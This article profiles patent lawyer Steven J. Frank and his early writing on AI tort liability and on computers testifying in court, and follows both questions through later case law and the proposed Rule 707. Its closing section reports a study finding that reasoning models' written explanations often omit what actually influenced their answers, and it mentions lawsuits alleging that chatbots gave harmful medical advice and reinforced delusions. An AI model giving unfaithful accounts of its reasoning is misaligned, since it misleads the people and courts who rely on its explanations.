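# Steven J. Frank: patent lawyer and early writer on AI law

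## What were Frank's training and career?

Steven J. Frank is a Boston-area lawyer who works on intellectual property (IP), which covers legal rights such as patents, copyrights, trademarks and trade secrets. He has also written about artificial intelligence and the law, published two novels and, with the art historian Andrea M. Frank, trained neural networks to judge who painted disputed pictures.

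Frank began writing on AI in 1987, a year after he finished law school, with an article in the Suffolk University Law Review called "Tort Adjudication and the Emergence of Artificial Intelligence Software". A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can claim damages. The article discussed who should pay when an AI program plays a part in an injury, a question the courts had barely addressed. In *What AI Practitioners Should Know about the Law Part Two* (1988), Frank wrote that no court had yet decided whether software counts as a product or a service in a tort case. The distinction matters because people hurt by a defective product usually don't have to prove that the seller was careless.

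Frank had in mind expert systems, programs that gave advice by applying rules or models their builders had learned from human specialists. Current AI works very differently, but courts still have to settle fault and causation when software contributes to an injury. Readers today can therefore check Frank's answers against what happened later.

### Chemistry, law school and a first firm

Frank graduated from Brown University in 1983 with a B.S. in chemistry and from Harvard Law School in 1986, both with honours, according to Chambers' *Steven J Frank* (2023), a profile in a directory that ranks lawyers. Patent lawyers often study a science first, because representing inventors before the US patent office generally requires scientific or technical training.

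By the spring of 1988 Frank was an attorney at Nutter, McClennen & Fish in Boston, according to the contributors' notes in *AI Magazine*, the journal of what was then the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The firm was founded by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who wrote the 1890 article "The Right to Privacy", according to Nutter's *Privacy and Data Security*.

The public record gives no reason why Frank, a new lawyer with a chemistry degree, chose AI as a subject. Lawyers and computer scientists with the same interest met in his city that year for *The First International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law* (1987), held from May 27 to 29, but nothing links Frank to the meeting.

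Frank was following AI researchers' own literature, not only what other lawyers wrote about it. The notes to Part Two of the *AI Magazine* article cite *The Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, a standard reference work, along with a *Science* article on how computers might understand language and a paper on a natural-language program from the Spring 1987 issue of *AI Magazine*. He seems to have had no formal training in computing at the time, since the earliest computing qualification in the Chambers profile dates from 2017.

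### Explaining the law to AI researchers

Frank wrote the law review article for lawyers and its two-part version in *AI Magazine* for the people who built AI systems. The spring issue's list of contributors included researchers from Carnegie Mellon, Lockheed and Xerox, and Frank was the only attorney on it.

In *What AI Practitioners Should Know about the Law Part One*, published in March 1988, Frank (1988) started from the premise that existing legal rules rest on assumptions about what humans do and control. As machines take over more cognitive tasks, Frank argued, those assumptions stop holding, and courts and lawmakers have to rethink principles that are older than the technology. He set out to identify the areas of law where the strain would be greatest and to suggest which way the law would move. A forecast this general is hard to score, because almost any important technology forces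 some rethinking of this kind.

Part One discussed what developers of AI systems could do to keep others from taking their work, and which legal ambiguities made the extent of that protection uncertain. Part Two, which appeared that summer, dealt with AI systems as the subject of lawsuits, covering tort liability and the computer as a witness.

The ambiguities about protection were serious ones. Software could come under copyright, patent or trade secret law, or a combination of them, as the US Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress, explained in *Legal Protection for Computer Software*. These cover different things:

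- Copyright was the most settled. Congress had amended the law in 1980 to provide explicitly for computer programs, which count as literary works. But copyright covers the way someone wrote a program and not the method the program carries out. A rival who writes fresh code for the same method is in the clear.
- A patent does cover the method, if the inventor can get one. Two Supreme Court decisions of the 1970s had ruled out patents on algorithms, and according to a history from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, people generally took them to put all software patents in question. In 1981 the Court accepted that a computer-controlled process for curing rubber was the kind of thing an inventor could patent, without settling how far this went for other programs.
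- Trade secret law asks only that the owner keep the thing secret. At the end of the 1970s the software industry still relied mainly on this, together with licence agreements that bound the customer. The weakness is that the right disappears once the secret is out, and it never worked against a competitor who independently arrived at the same idea.

Developers who read *AI Magazine* in spring 1988 had roughly the same problem as a hypothetical company that had spent two years turning a geologist's knowledge into several hundred rules about where to drill. Most of the company's value would be in those rules. Copyright would stop a competitor from copying them as written, but probably not from stating the same knowledge in other words. Patent protection was uncertain. The company could try to keep the rules secret, but that would be harder when the product's selling point was that it could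 explain its reasoning to customers.

### Novels, then Goodwin Procter and Morgan Lewis

It is unclear where Frank practised in the 1990s. Frank published a novel in 1997, *The Uncertainty Principle*, a romance set at MIT about a student who thinks he can take the mystery out of life, love and even the weather. Frank said in Luck (1997), *Interview with Steven J Frank*, that the aim was "to celebrate the soul of the techie". Frank also wrote a second novel, *The Sell-Out*. The author's note to a comic piece describes Frank as "a Boston lawyer who struggles not to write like one".

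By 2006 Frank was a partner at the Boston firm Goodwin Procter, specializing in IP and related business deals, according to the author's note for his book *Intellectual Property for Managers and Investors* (2006). He later moved to Morgan Lewis, though it is unclear when. In 2023 Chambers listed him there as a partner and deputy leader of the firm's IP technology practice, and ranked him in Band 4 for intellectual property, where Band 1 is the highest. It is unclear whether he still practises at the firm in 2026.

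According to the same profile, whose text Frank supplied, part of the job is patent prosecution. This means drafting a patent application and arguing for it before a patent office. The lawyer finds out from the inventor what is new, describes it fully enough for another specialist to reproduce it, and finishes with a set of numbered claims. Each claim is a single sentence defining what the owner will be able to stop other people from doing. An examiner then looks through earlier patents and publications (the "prior art") and typically rejects some of the claims as old or obvious. The lawyer argues back, or narrows the claims until they clear the prior art. The owner can no longer stop people from doing what a narrowed claim used to cover, so much of the skill is in giving up no more than necessary.

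Frank also analyses infringement, which means comparing a finished claim with somebody's product. As a rule, the product infringes only if it has every element in the claim, so a competitor who leaves one out may be safe. The exact wording a lawyer chooses when drafting a claim can therefore matter a great deal years later.

The rest of Frank's practice concerns deals. He reports having negotiated licences worth millions of dollars, both within the US and internationally. In a licence, the owner keeps the right but permits someone else to use it, usually for money. Some of the agreements are technology transfers, in which a university or research institute lets a company develop its scientists' inventions.

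IP due diligence is the checking that an investor or buyer does before putting money into a company. Suppose a start-up's only real asset is a program that two founders wrote with help from a freelancer. Under US law, the freelancer usually owns the copyright in the part they wrote unless a signed document transfers it. Without that document, the investor would be paying for a program the company doesn't fully own. A lawyer doing due diligence looks for such gaps, and checks whether the company's patents cover what it sells and whether anyone else's patents could block those sales.

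### Writing for managers and investors

Frank's one book on the law, *Intellectual Property for Managers and Investors*, grew out of the same kind of work. Cambridge University Press published it in February 2006 for readers who make decisions about IP without being lawyers or engineers. According to the publisher, technologists have the ideas and lawyers know the rules, but managers and investors struggle to turn the two into a strategy. The publisher says the book presents IP "as a weapon, as a shield, and as a monetizable asset", and gives managers a working knowledge of how to build it up and investors a way to judge how strong a company's position is.

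The book is short, with 165 pages of main text in seven chapters:

| Chapter | Pages |
|---|---|
| Sketching the IP landscape | 24 |
| Making the strategic choice | 18 |
| Building an IP strategy | 27 |
| Implementation | 29 |
| Surviving IP disputes | 15 |
| Giving diligence its due | 25 |
| Licensing and related transactions | 27 |

The shortest chapter covers disputes. Diligence and licensing together take up nearly a third of the text, as one would expect from a lawyer who specialized in transactions. No chapter title mentions artificial intelligence or software.

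A reviewer in the *Journal of Product Information Management* wrote that the book "should be required reading for senior managers who work in business development" and recommended it for in-house seminars. The publisher chose that quotation, so it is weak evidence of how readers in general received the book. Cambridge's page shows only two works that cite it, but executives rarely write papers, so citations are not a good measure of a manual for them.

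Frank also published shorter pieces for company lawyers in the *Corporate Counsel Business Journal*. He begins "Surviving Intellectual-Property Due Diligence" by describing how intellectual property, once a dull legal expense, became part of strategy for everyone from research institutions to hedge funds. "Making Patent Committees Proactive" is about the groups inside companies that decide which of their employees' inventions to patent. Frank observed that investors expect a company to have such a committee, but that companies often behave "like your parents with a brand-new iPod", aware that they ought to have one but unsure what it is for.

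### Back to school, and back to AI

Frank returned to studying about thirty years after the Suffolk article. He earned a certificate in computer science through MIT's online XSeries programme in 2017 and a graduate certificate in artificial intelligence from Columbia University in 2018. He and Andrea Frank began their art research that same year. The research was a sideline to his legal work, and he was still a partner at Morgan Lewis when the couple's results on the *Salvator Mundi*, a painting that some experts doubt is by Leonardo da Vinci, drew attention in NVIDIA's *An AI for Fine Art* and the chip company's podcast episode *Real or Not Real*.

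Frank also began writing about AI again, this time about art. *The Work of Art in an Age of Mechanical Generation* (Frank, 2021) discussed a 2017 experiment in which members of the public could not tell an AI system's pictures from those of recognised artists. The AI's pictures fooled them at least 75% of the time, and many viewers preferred them. Frank granted that the study was randomized and double-blind but rejected the comparison with the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can hold a conversation like a person. He argued that the viewers had no expertise in art or AI and were giving a gut reaction on criteria that nobody had spelled out. He seems right, at least about the label, because the judge in Alan Turing's proposed test questions the machine and tries to catch it out, while these viewers only had to look at pictures.

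## Who did Frank think should pay when AI software causes harm?

Frank thought that who should pay depended on how much human judgment came between a program and the person it harmed. If a doctor or an engineer reviewed the output, that professional would usually have to pay. Once people trusted a program enough to let it act without review, the companies behind it would have to pay more of the cost.

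The steps that follow come from Part Two of the *AI Magazine* article, where Frank condensed the argument of the 1987 Suffolk article.

In *Expert System Liability*, a December message to an AI mailing list, Cole (1987) expected a plaintiff's lawyer to sue everyone involved with a faulty expert system, because the law did not make clear who was liable. Frank tried to work out which of those defendants would end up paying.

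### Fault, products and services

Frank reduced tort liability to two variables, the standard of care the law expects of the defendant and a causal link between the defendant's failure to meet it and the injury. He thought policy shaped both. Any accident has too many causes for logic alone to settle who pays, so judges cut off liability at some degree of remoteness, and where they set that limit determines how much loss defendants bear.

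The usual standard is negligence, under which defendants pay if they failed to act as a reasonably prudent person would have. Strict liability does not require carelessness. Someone hurt by a power saw whose guard snaps off has to show that the saw was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Sellers of products face strict liability, while providers of services generally answer only for negligence. According to Frank, this is because product sellers can spread a loss over many customers through the price, not because products are more dangerous. A consultant with six clients can't spread a loss this way, but if a defect injures one buyer in 100,000 and each injury costs $1 million, a product seller can cover it by adding $10 to the price.

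Software didn't fit this scheme well. Frank thought the classification should depend on how closely the supplier worked with the customer. Building an expert system required long immersion in the client's field, so the first contract looked like a service. If the supplier then sold the finished program to everyone in the trade, those later deals might look like product sales. The same code could therefore come under two standards, and Frank accepted that some ambiguity was inevitable.

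Courts had more often decided a related question, whether software is a "good" under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law behind most US rules on sales. Levy and Bell (1990) collected the cases in *Software Product Liability*, and some fit Frank's test. An Indiana court found that a supplier who designed a data-processing system for one customer had provided a service. In a Wisconsin case, $55,968 of the $59,828 that a company paid for custom software went on labour and support, and the court again found a service. But a federal appeals court classed another software package as a good even though the supplier had trained the customer's staff, made repairs and supplied upgrades. The judges considered that help incidental to the sale, whereas Frank's test would have counted it in favour of a service.

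Those were contract disputes. On strict liability, Levy and Bell had to reason from cases about published information, in which courts had reached different results. Courts had treated aviation charts as products and applied strict liability when errors in them led to crashes. A Florida court refused to do the same for a cookbook after a reader ate an ingredient from one of its recipes and was poisoned. People rely on an expert system as they do on a chart, but it gives them advice, as a cookbook does.

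### The doctor and the diagnostic program

Frank's main example was a doctor who enters a patient's symptoms into a diagnostic expert system, accepts its wrong diagnosis and prescribes a treatment that injures the patient.

Frank expected the doctor to be liable to the patient. Only licensed doctors may practise medicine, so a doctor who blames the program admits letting a computer practise it. Professions that bar outsiders from their work have to accept full responsibility for misjudgments in it. The doctor's own decision would also probably count as a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the legal link between the developer's mistake and the injury.

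The licensing half of this argument is weaker than it looks, because a law that limits what a doctor may delegate doesn't establish what the doctor actually did. If a doctor followed the program blindly, the doctor behaved badly, but the program still contributed to the injury. Frank partly conceded this when he went on to ask what would happen if the error did come from the program.

After paying the patient, the doctor might sue the developer to get the money back. The doctor would first have to prove that the program was defective, and a wrong diagnosis doesn't prove that. The law requires only that a human doctor's diagnosis be reasonable, and reasonable diagnoses are sometimes wrong. If a rare disease looks exactly like a common one, a careful specialist and a correctly written program may both diagnose the common one. But a program that confuses two units of measurement in a blood test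 has a programming error. Frank thought it would be formidably hard to separate programming errors from legitimate mistakes of judgment.

Courts also generally allowed strict liability claims only for physical injury and property damage. The patient has a physical injury, but the doctor has only lost money, so the doctor has to prove negligence even if the program counts as a product. Levy and Bell cite the 1987 article for this limit on claims for financial loss, along with a piece from the *New York Law Journal*. They used the article for a general rule of product liability, not for anything specific to AI. It is unclear how widely other writers used it.

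Negligence would be hard to prove against a developer who had debugged the program with reasonable care and warned users of its limitations. How much care is reasonable depends on the design. A "shallow" expert system uses rules of thumb to go straight from symptoms to conclusions, while a "deep" one contains a model of what causes what. For example, a shallow system might use a rule that treats fever as a sign of a certain infection. That rule fails if the patient has taken something that lowers fever, but a deep system that models both the infection and the drug could still get the answer right.

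Frank expected deep systems to give acceptable results across the whole useful range of their causal model. He therefore thought courts would demand more vigilance from developers of shallow systems, or of deep ones with fragile models. Language models have no explicit causal model that a developer could point to in court, so by this reasoning their developers should have to test extensively and give prominent warnings.

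Frank spent little time on the patient's own claim, the one that would worry a developer most. The patient was physically hurt, so the economic-loss limit doesn't apply. If the program is a product, the patient doesn't need to prove carelessness either. That leaves the developer relying on the difficulty of proving a defect and the argument that the doctor's decision broke the causal chain.

### Factories, design offices and trust

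Frank applied the same reasoning to industry. Software that helps make a product can directly cause an injury, because any work it does without an independent human check may contribute to a defect. For example, if a program sets the temperature of a weld and nobody checks it, a bad setting can result in a defective ladder. Developers of computer-aided manufacturing systems could expect more liability as their software took over more of the process.

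Developers faced less risk of liability for computer-aided design. Design involves more basic and creative decisions, and Frank expected human engineers to stay involved for much longer. An engineer who reviews a program's drawing of the ladder, changes it and approves it has made several decisions that could break the chain of causation.

Frank concluded that greater trustworthiness inevitably brings greater liability. People give a more reliable program more to do and check it less, so although it should cause fewer accidents per use, a larger share of the remaining accidents is traced to it. Frank wrote that the computers' "owners" would become more responsible, but he didn't say whether he meant the developer or an organization running the program, such as a hospital.

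He also predicted that the standards for judging humans and machines would begin to merge as their tasks grew similar. A 1985 ruling by the US tax authority already pointed that way. Levy and Bell report that the authority held a programmer liable as a tax preparer after a program for personal tax returns got one wrong because the programmer hadn't updated it for a change in the law. They saw a fairness problem in extending this approach to medical software, because the programmer usually isn't a doctor and depends on what doctors say.

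Courts mostly took the opposite view to Frank's, which seems to have been early at best. Tobey's *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* found that US courts had almost universally refused to hold software engineers to the professional standards that apply to doctors and lawyers. Tobey saw pressure for change because AI was quickly replacing professionals who do owe those duties.

### Does a human decision still protect the developer?

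*The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, a 2017 student note in the *Texas Law Review*, argued that superseding cause was disappearing as a complete defence and that AI developers shouldn't count on it. Most courts now ask only whether the later human act was foreseeable. In a 1980 New York case, a driver who had skipped his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a construction site, badly burning a worker. The court let a jury decide whether the contractor should have foreseen such an accident, even though nobody could have predicted exactly how it would happen.

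That decision came seven years before Frank's article, and it poses a problem for the doctor example. A diagnostic program is made for doctors to rely on, so their reliance is much easier to foresee than a seizure at the wheel.

The other change is comparative fault, which lets a jury divide responsibility by percentage. Under older rules, judges often had to put the whole loss on one party, and superseding cause could spare a defendant who was only slightly to blame. If a jury now values the patient's injury at $1 million and assigns 90% of the fault to the doctor and 10% to the developer, the developer owes $100,000 in some states. In states that keep joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $1 million from the developer, who then has to pursue the doctor for the other $900,000. Frank's doctor might benefit too, since a defendant who has paid more than their share can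 often recover the excess from the others.

Still, "disappearing" is too strong. The note itself quotes a 1996 Supreme Court opinion, according to which at least 44 of the 46 states with comparative fault still recognised superseding cause. A developer can still raise Frank's defence, though it has become less dependable.

OpenAI has made a similar argument over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company asked a federal court to dismiss three suits, arguing that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A gunman's crime is a far more natural superseding cause than a doctor's decision to trust medical software, so a win for OpenAI wouldn't help the developer in Frank's example much.

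Karnow (1996), in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, expected causation to fail for another reason. Karnow imagined a program that detects a user's phone calls to Los Angeles, finds a trip there in the calendar and books the flight without asking. Such programs would depend on many others, run by different companies, and when something went wrong there might be no single component at fault. Frank, by contrast, assumed one identifiable program and, usually, one identifiable person checking it. Karnow proposed a "Turing Registry" that would compensate victims without proof of legal causation.

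Negligence law may be hard to apply to AI even when it is clear what caused the harm. Suppose a program reads scans more accurately than the doctor but can't give reasons. The doctor will usually be wrong to override it, but can't act as a check on it without sometimes doing so. That makes it hard to say which of its errors a prudent doctor would have caught. The program might also make fewer mistakes overall but more on one group of patients, so a choice that looks careful on average could hurt someone in that group. Courts have adapted negligence to new machines before, as people learned what could go wrong and how to avoid it. That adaptation works less well if the errors stay unpredictable however familiar the machine becomes.

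### When the program talks to the patient

Frank doubted that AI programs would reach consumers directly "any time soon", because they were enormously expensive to produce and licensed professions had shown that they could protect their fields. He thought many of the programs would aid human experts for the foreseeable future.

This was reasonable for expert systems in medicine, though software applying specialist rules was already reaching ordinary people, as with the tax program. It is plainly out of date now. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive. They say the chatbot was in effect practising medicine without a licence. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, the plaintiff says ChatGPT's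 inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

A court may reject these allegations, but they describe Frank's example without the doctor. He had allowed for that case, writing that a buyer who relies solely on a program can trace the harm directly to it, and that the causal link in a consulting relationship is also direct if the computer communicates directly with the injured person. His forecast of the market was wrong, but his account of what would follow in that event seems sound.

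Frank's test for whether software is a product or a service depends on how involved the supplier is with the customer, which is harder to judge for a chatbot. Millions of people use the same system, and no employee of the company tailors it to them, which suggests a product. But the company runs it on its own servers and keeps changing it, and the program responds to each user individually. In 1987, Frank had no reason to decide whether automated responses count as involvement. He justified strict liability by arguing that sellers can spread losses across many buyers, and that argument favours treating a chatbot as a product.

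The best-known US ruling on the question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company argued that strict liability didn't apply because the chatbot was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. On May 21, 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case, holding that the app was a product for claims based on its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

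This resembles the old distinction between the chart and the cookbook. The distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check, which is a matter of design, but much harder to apply to a harmful sentence from a chatbot, because the company's training choices shape what the chatbot says.

Lawyers disagree about what the ruling decided. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* treats it as a finding that the app is a product, within the limit the judge set. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the question remained open. The judge used the word "product", but at a stage when courts assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The case then settled, so the plaintiff never had to prove that the app had a defect or that the defect caused the death. A single trial judge's ruling also doesn't bind other courts.

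More decisions may come from California. On February 3, 2026, an order in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) coordinated a group of suits against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI released it without adequate safety testing, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), which counts twelve suits. A related federal case is going ahead separately. Both sets of plaintiffs plead strict liability and negligence, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), so they can fall back on negligence if a court decides that ChatGPT is a service. In the Florida State University suits, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT can't be considered a product.

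Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on June 1, 2026, when more than 20 suits were already pending against the company, according to Stan (2026) in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight more states sued on October 14.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes software a product whether it runs on the customer's device or the supplier's servers, so the mode of supply that troubled Frank no longer matters there. The directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, so courts have yet to apply it. Injured people don't have to prove fault, but they must show a defect and a causal link. A court can presume either one if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

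Under the directive, a developer's liability isn't reduced because someone else's act also contributed to the damage. Frank's patient could therefore claim compensation from the developer of a defective program even if the doctor had also been careless. The doctor would be no better off than in 1987, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss.

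## Did Frank think a computer could testify in court?

Frank thought that a computer could one day serve as an expert witness, but that no computer in 1988 was close. He wrote in the second half of Part Two of the *AI Magazine* article that such a witness would have to answer lawyers' questions and defend its reasoning.

Frank thought lawyers would have reason to want a computer as a witness because it would answer faster and more accurately than a human expert, have more knowledge at hand, and stay calm under hostile questioning. He also thought the courtroom would suit AI researchers because its fixed rules and specialized vocabulary made it more structured than most places where people talk.

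### The oath and the hearsay rule

Courts no longer insist on the traditional oath, but a witness must still affirm, under penalty of perjury, that the testimony is true. Frank wrote that no machine could do this, because none was capable of anything like voluntary moral choice. A human would have to answer for the truth of the output, whether the programmer, the user or the party who called the computer as a witness.

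Frank seems too quick to treat this as an administrative inconvenience. Perjury means lying knowingly, so the threat of punishment guards against a programmer rigging the code but not against honest mistakes in it.

He considered the hearsay rule a much bigger obstacle. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true, and courts generally exclude it. Frank traced the rule to the 1603 trial of Sir Walter Raleigh for plotting treason against King James I. The main evidence was a sworn statement and a letter by Lord Cobham, Raleigh's alleged co-conspirator. Raleigh said that Cobham had recanted and asked to question him, but the prosecutor, Sir Edward Coke, refused to produce Cobham. Coke instead called a boat pilot, who testified that someone in Portugal had told him Raleigh and Cobham would cut the king's throat. Raleigh protested that this was "the saying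 of some wild Jesuit or beggarly priest". The jury convicted him anyway, and he was eventually executed.

Raleigh could question the pilot about what he had heard, but only the person in Portugal could have explained how they knew it. Frank thought a computer printout was like that absent person's remark. Unless the computer could answer questions independently, he considered its output "unalterably hearsay" and presumptively inadmissible.

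Some computer output could be admitted despite the rule. Courts accepted routine business records, which often included the output of software that merely automated office work. A bank's automatic monthly statement would usually qualify, but a program's opinion on why a bridge fell, prepared for the trial, would not. The rule also applies only to evidence offered for the truth of its content. Frank's example was a supposedly mute witness who says "I can speak!" Any word, even "Banana", would have proved that the witness could speak. In the same way, a party could use a printout to prove that somebody had used a computer, even if the court ignored what was printed on it.

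### What the computer would have to do

Frank thought a computer had to hold a conversation to get past the hearsay rule as a witness. He divided this into three steps: turning speech into text, working out what the text meant, and putting an answer into words.

He thought speech recognition mattered least, since courts already let deaf and mute witnesses use written questions and answers. Lawyers would still want a computer that could talk, because jurors are less likely to fall asleep during a real exchange.

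Understanding was harder, because people leave much of what they mean unsaid. Frank suggested that scripts, which are stored descriptions of how a familiar kind of event usually goes, might help. Trials follow familiar patterns, so a program with a script for them might need less general knowledge of the world. The program then had to suit its answer to the jury, as a good witness does, by judging how much detail jurors could follow and rephrasing whatever they found unclear.

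Even a fluent computer would still face cross-examination, which lawyers and judges regard as the acid test of a witness's credibility. Suppose a program testifies that a footbridge fell because its bolts had corroded. Frank listed four things that the opposing lawyer would probe:

- The witness's qualifications and experience. Frank called this merely descriptive, so a computer could presumably manage it.
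- The facts and scientific premises behind the opinion. The lawyer might ask where the program got its figure for how fast the bolts rust, and whether engineers respect that source. The program would have to trace its conclusion back to its origins.
- The soundness of the conclusion. The lawyer might ask the program to suppose that the bolts were two years old instead of twenty. If it still blamed corrosion, the jury would have reason to doubt it. The program would have to rework its reasoning fast enough to keep up with the dialogue.
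- Bias. A human engineer might look down on a rival school of thought and discount its methods.

Frank thought bias was among the hardest things to build into a computer's range of answers. Developers of an expert system copied specialists' preferences along with their knowledge, and programming choices could add more bias. For example, a program needs some way to choose between conflicting rules. If the bridge program always applies its corrosion rules before its overloading rules, it will tend to identify corrosion as the cause, even though none of its rules contains that preference.

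A program that got its rules from people couldn't explain why those people believed them. Developers could add the background by hand just for cross-examination, or human experts could stand by to fill in the gaps, but Frank thought either would make the computer "a most ungainly witness". He concluded that only a system that developed and maintained its own knowledge would have enough information about its sources to defend them. Such a system would have to evaluate, select and absorb raw information independently, which AI researchers were far from achieving.

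He nevertheless ended by predicting that judges would let sophisticated computers testify even before they could communicate perfectly. He expected scepticism to fade as people came to recognize computers as authoritative sources, and he thought courts would want their help in reaching fair verdicts.

### How courts admitted the output without the witness

US courts did become more willing to accept computer output, but mostly by deciding that the hearsay rule didn't apply to it. In a leading case, decided by a federal appeals court, a man arrested near the Mexican border said he had still been in Mexico at the time. A Border Patrol agent had recorded the coordinates of the arrest on a GPS device. Prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth satellite image with a digital tack at those coordinates, north of the border. The defence lawyer could question the agent about the coordinates, but not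 about the image or the tack, because the agent hadn't generated them.

In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado*, Kozinski (2015) wrote for the court that the satellite image, like a photograph, made no assertion, but the tack did. The tack would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had placed and labelled it by hand. The judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth, got an identical tack, and concluded that the program had placed it automatically. Federal rules define a statement as a person's assertion, so the tack wasn't hearsay. Five other federal appeals courts had already held that machine statements aren't hearsay, the earliest in 2003.

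This is the opposite of Frank's conclusion. The federal rules already described the maker of a hearsay statement as a person in 1988, so "unalterably" was too strong even when he wrote it. But not all courts read hearsay law that way. In 2008, a Delaware court excluded MapQuest driving estimates as hearsay. Roth (2017) cites the case in *Machine Testimony*.

Kozinski accepted that a machine might malfunction or be tampered with. He said those concerns were covered by the rules on authentication, which require the party offering the evidence to show that the machine is reliable and that the data entered were accurate. Nobody had to show that in this case because the defendant had objected only on hearsay grounds.

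Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, thought this approach overlooked that jurors who rely on a machine's claim trust it much as they trust a witness, and that it can mislead them. Its programming might make it report a falsehood, its output might be ambiguous, or it might analyse an event wrongly. Roth called these "black box dangers" and argued that they are more likely to go unnoticed when nobody can examine how the machine works.

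Frank wanted a human to answer for the computer's output. Responding to this general idea, Roth argued that programmers and operators may share responsibility for a machine's claim but aren't its only source. A human expert who just repeats the machine's result can give "a veneer of scrutiny" while the machine itself is not examined.

Roth didn't propose excluding risky machines altogether, partly because lawyers had turned to machine evidence to avoid the weaknesses of human witnesses. Roth's proposed safeguards included letting the other side run the program with different inputs before trial, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to an expert. This would serve the same purpose as Frank's question about the two-year-old bolts, without requiring the program to understand English.

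Frank was therefore right that courts would accept evidence from computers, but wrong about how this would come about. By 2017, according to Roth, courts routinely admitted the results of complex proprietary programs, including software that measures alcohol on the breath and expert systems that interpret mixed DNA samples. These programs didn't need to be good at conversation, because courts admitted their results without requiring them to converse.

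### Where proposed Rule 707 stands

The proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would make some of this evidence harder to admit. The existing Rule 702 requires an expert's testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. That covers an expert who uses AI to reach a conclusion, but it doesn't clearly cover a party who submits the AI's output directly or through a witness who only ran the program. Rule 707 would apply the same standards to that output.

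The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published the proposal for comment in August 2025. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, by the committee's chair, Furman (2026), describes the responses as mixed. The American Civil Liberties Union, the New York City Bar Association and others said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some commenters saw no problem yet. Written testimony for a January hearing, published by U.S. Courts (2026), called it improbable that anyone would offer such evidence without an expert.

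On May 7, 2026, the committee redrafted the rule instead of advancing it. The new version would ordinarily require a human expert to explain how the AI reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as validation tests with a low error rate. The party offering the evidence would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. The committee planned to consult technology experts at its fall meeting.

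As of late 2026, Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider project of writing rules for AI. Ontario appears to be moving faster. Its Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to have the text ready in November, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026).

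Frank and the US committee both started from the fact that nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Frank concluded that the hearsay rule should exclude its output. Furman reported that the rule probably doesn't apply, because cross-examination is the remedy for hearsay and can't work here. The committee's view is more practical because it leads to questions a court can answer, such as how often the program has been wrong.

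Rule-makers now also worry about fabricated evidence, which Frank didn't discuss. The committee has drafted a rule on deepfakes that would require a party who calls a video fake to first present some evidence that it is. The other side would then have to prove that the video is more likely than not authentic. The committee is holding the draft back for now, partly because only fifteen of the judges who answered a survey said they had dealt with the issue.

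AI has also reached courtrooms in a form Frank didn't consider. The family of a man killed in 2021 used AI to make a video in which his likeness spoke in an Arizona court, according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. Bontke (2026) reports in *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence* that an appeals court upheld the manslaughter conviction but ordered a new sentencing hearing after the trial judge relied on the video. The video was a victim's statement, not expert testimony, so the case is only weak evidence of how judges would treat Frank's computer witness.

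### Could a language model pass Frank's test?

Current language models meet the conversational requirements. They can understand a lawyer's question, adjust the answer to a jury, rephrase it on request and respond to a changed assumption within seconds. Other software can handle the speech if necessary. The models don't need a special script for trials because they were trained on enormous amounts of text.

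It is much less clear that language models can defend their reasoning. Frank expected a system that built its own knowledge to be familiar with the foundations of that knowledge. Language models learn from data rather than hand-written rules, but the result is a huge set of numbers that even their developers struggle to interpret. An expert system could at least list the rules it had used, so learning has made a system's reasoning harder to explain.

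In a draft note to Rule 707, the committee advises that if nobody can explain how an AI process reached its result, courts should usually find that its reliability hasn't been established. A language model will readily generate an explanation when prompted, but that isn't enough, because the explanation may not match what actually produced the answer.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed a model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only 25% of the time, and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. A lawyer looking for bias wants to know what influenced the answer, and the written reasoning often omitted it. Both models are now old, so these figures may not hold for current ones.

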